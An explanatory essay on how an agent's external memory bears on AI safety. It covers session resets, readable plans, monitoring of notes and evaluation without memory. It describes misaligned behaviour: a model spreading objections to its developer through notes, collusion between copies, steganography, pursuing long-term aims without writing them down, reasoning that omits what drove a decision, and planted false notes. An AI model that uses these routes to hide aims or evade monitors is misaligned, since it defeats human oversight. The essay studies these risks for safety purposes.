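If part of an agent's ability on long tasks is stored outside the model, people can erase it, read it, or mistakenly leave it out of a test. Each possibility has led to a safety argument, and these arguments weaken as more of the ability lies in the model.

### Sessions that leave nothing behind

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that even extremely capable AI systems don't need to accumulate memories. A brilliant scientist who could no longer form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. It is easy to separate problem-solving ability from memory in software, since a developer can release a fixed version of a system and run a fresh copy for each task.

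Drexler expected several benefits. A system can't use or pass on information it never received. A system whose task ends in a minute gains nothing from long-term projects such as acquiring resources, and developers who optimise it for speed will tend to remove any such planning as waste. Fresh copies checking each other's answers would also find it harder to collude, because they would face each question as a one-off, with no shared history to help them coordinate a deception.

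None of these measures makes a system weaker within a session, and a reset removes only what the store contributes. In the invented two-by-two example, erasing memory lowers the strong model from 80% to 50%, which is still above the 30% that the weak model reaches with its memory. So a limit that was strict enough for one model may be too loose for a more capable successor.

Resets can also clear out bad material. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a model that usually behaves well but occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. In one session it writes a note about this objection. In later sessions it reads the note and acts on it, so the rare attitude becomes common. The developer can delete the memory store and return to the original model. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear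 example. A reset also works only if the fault is in the store, because a fault in the weights remains.

### What a reset leaves in place

Limiting the size of a store restricts an agent less than one might expect. In the million-step Towers of Hanoi run, each call passed on the position of 20 disks and the previous move. Four bytes are enough to number the roughly 3.5 billion possible positions, and the move fits in a fifth. Such a small record was enough because every call also received a complete strategy, but a model that already knows a strategy could also manage with a small record.

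Erasing the store completely would have ended that run. It would disrupt a coding agent less, because the agent can pick up its work from the repository. Redwood Research counts codebases and chat workspaces as forms of long-term memory for this reason. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) adds task lists, permissions, login credentials and workspaces that several agents share. An agent that has lost its notes may still have a half-finished purchase and a working password. Other agents can also hold information and send it back after the reset, and a user can do the same by pasting yesterday's output into today's session.

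Deletion is often incomplete, because a deleted record can survive in a summary made from it. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that researchers pay more attention to accumulating and retrieving stored state than to revoking or repairing it. They propose a test that scores whether a system changes and restores its records properly, rather than how well it answers questions.

Clearing an agent's memory after every session also restricts it less than it did in 2023, because context windows have grown and a session can now hold over a hundred times as much text. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens, although some of that presumably depends on summaries or notes. A limit on tokens, actions or hours would at least not loosen when the window grows.

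Resets should work best for tasks like those Drexler had in mind, such as translating a text or judging a proposed design, where the agent doesn't need to keep anything for the next task. For an agent that maintains software, a complete reset would mean deleting the software.

Drexler published the report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, though the technology had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated. Agents that keep notes for months fit the model less well, and developers have a strong reason to build them. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, also uses the example of a person who can't form new memories, but to argue that such a person would have trouble holding an office job, since even data entry involves learning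 which errors are common. Agents would be limited in the same way if a company erased their memories.

### Plans in plain language

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) see the memory store as a reason for optimism. Their main example is Smallville, where an overseer can learn what an agent will do by reading its plans. A less capable AI system could read them automatically.

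They apply this to a model that secretly develops its own goals. The weights stay fixed while the agent works, so the model could pursue a long-term plan only by storing information about it in the agent's memory, where the plan "would not be secret".

They also quantify the benefit, starting from four probabilities that Carlsmith (2021) gave for the steps leading to a catastrophe in which people lose control of advanced AI. Each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the overall risk. The third column shows a recalculation that changes only the step that depends on spotting dangerous plans.

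| | Carlsmith | Only detection improves | Larger reduction | Smaller reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until people lose power permanently | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| That outcome is a catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Overall risk | 10% | 1% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

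Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the reductions as illustrations and did not measure them. They reduce the first two figures because people can state an agent's goals in ordinary language. Readable memory is mainly relevant to the third figure, so in their scheme it accounts for at most a tenfold reduction by itself.

They also suggest that the safest way forward may be to give agents better memory and tools without dramatically improving the model. The added ability would then sit in the memory and tools, where people can read it. This approach depends on a good memory store making up for a weaker model, and the experiments here give limited support for that. Weaker models still did much worse than stronger ones when both used the same Minecraft library or Slay the Spire 2 store. A developer who followed this advice would probably give up a lot of performance.

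*Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (Herd, 2023) makes a similar case for agents that plan and remember in English. People can give such an agent ethical goals in words. The scaffold can then put those goals back into the context window and request human inspection when a plan might conflict with them. Herd considers this a large advantage over systems whose goals exist only in their weights, but not a complete solution.

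One difficulty he raises is the volume of text. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about six billion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need 300,000 hours to read them, or about 150 years of full-time work. Overseers would have to rely on other models to search the text. Another difficulty he raises is steganography, the hiding of a message inside text that looks innocent.

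A note may be dangerous without looking dangerous, even if it contains no hidden message. Herd says an agent might learn at work which folder a certain report belongs in, or that "LLM agents are a type of person". The second reads like an ordinary belief, but it could change how the agent applies an instruction not to harm people.

### Aims that never reach the store

A model may be able to pursue a long-term aim without writing it down, contrary to the assumption behind the argument about secrecy. Every session starts from the same weights, so if a model tends to reach the same conclusion whenever it sees a certain situation, it can work towards the same end in session after session. It only needs to see how far the work has got, which the repository or the inbox may show. The five-byte record in the Towers of Hanoi run also contained no statement of the goal.

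Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that the model would have no incentive to mislead, because nobody tells it that its output controls an agent. That fairly described Smallville. But current scaffolds tell the model which tools it has and when to read its notes, and Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that its vending-machine business was a simulation.

Written reasoning can also omit what produced a decision. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added hints towards a particular answer to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and the models sometimes argued for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and that they could not reproduce the errors with GPT-4. The first reply is weak because an agent's prompt includes whatever the scaffold retrieves, even a false note like the one that ruined an early Pokémon run. An outsider could plant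 such a note deliberately, and Ding and colleagues point out that it may take effect long after the session in which the agent stored it.

Notes may also fail to show an inspector what guides an agent's next action, because the agent may never read them. In Vending-Bench, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote daily summaries that it never opened.

Inspectors can check whether a memory entry affects an agent's behaviour by deleting it and running the task again, as *Memory as Belief* does to find useful lessons. Redwood Research suggests looking for memories that alter behaviour in worrying ways, and for entries that agents refer to unusually often. It also proposes using a second copy of the model to monitor the agent's actions without reading its memories. A harmful note can't influence that copy, but the copy may lack the background to recognise a bad action.

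### When lessons move into the weights

Both arguments assume the weights are fixed, but developers can train a model on what its agents have learned. Herd counts this as one of three kinds of agent memory, along with managing the context window and retrieving stored text. Redwood Research describes a version in which a company retrains its model every few days on recent code and conversations. Deleting the original notes would not remove what the model had learned from them, and nobody could read that knowledge in the weights as they could in a file.

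In a small example from ALFWorld, an expert rule sheet improved an agent, and further training added 15 points. Anyone can read the rule sheet, but not what the agent learned from the training.

The founders of Engram, a start-up interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, aim to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model can work with the same knowledge of the company as a long-serving employee.

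Text has been the cheaper form of memory so far. A commenter on Herd's post notes that training a separate model for each user would tie that user to particular machines, while a provider can send text to any idle one. Another commenter, the writer Gwern, concluded that ChatGPT's memory in 2025 worked by retrieval, because it either had access to something from an earlier session or didn't, whereas training would probably have left vaguer traces of many sessions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also expect customers and governments to prefer systems they can understand. Redwood Research is less confident and warns that text may become uncompetitive if models can store and reuse their internal activity directly.

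### Capability tests without memory

Developers and outside evaluators test whether models can do dangerous things, such as break into computer networks, partly to decide which safeguards they need. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards once a model succeeds on 60% of a set of tasks. The strong model in the two-by-two example scores 50% without memory, so the extra safeguards aren't required. Customers then run it with memory, which raises its score to 80%. Testing without memory understates the strong model's score by 30 points and the weak model's by only 10.

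Any gap between an agent's performance with and without memory could widen as models improve. The best-known evidence is the threefold larger gain from memory that Anthropic reported for Fable 5 in Slay the Spire. The same announcement includes results for hacking and biology, but not how much memory changes them.

Evaluators can't just add a standard allowance for memory, though. In Slay the Spire 2 the strongest and weakest models gained almost equally, and in the ten-model study notes lowered the average score. A badly chosen memory system could make a dangerous model look safer than it is. Evaluators have to find a memory system that works, which is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability.

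METR's original paper on time horizons acknowledges that elicitation can make a very large difference, and treats the published figures as reasonable lower bounds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) offers some reassurance about scaffolds, since Claude Code and Codex did no better than METR's simpler scaffolds. But those tests gave agents self-contained tasks and no notes from earlier projects. Herd suspects that METR's tasks may not need much memory. The tasks also left little room for improvement, because the newest models could already do most of them by January 2026, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

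Outside evaluators also depend on developers for information. METR judged that further development of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk over the following six months if trends held. It based this judgment on its own tests, the model's written reasoning, and what OpenAI told it about elicitation and about the tools and access the model would have. Evaluators need to know what memory customers will get in order to test the agent those customers will use.

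A better test would run the same dangerous tasks with no memory store, with a store the model fills during practice, and with one prepared by experts or a stronger model. The highest of the three scores is the one that matters for safety. The third condition is important because text is easy to copy, so a weaker model can use notes a stronger model has already written even when access to the stronger model is restricted. In the ExpeL experiment, gpt-3.5-turbo gained far more from GPT-4's lessons than from its own.

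Even this test can't reproduce a memory store that thousands of sessions will build after release. Evaluators can create an artificial store of the same size, but Redwood Research points out that they can't simulate the long process that determines which memories survive. It suggests repeating safety audits during deployment, but warns that this takes substantial resources and that the auditors may already be busy with the next model.
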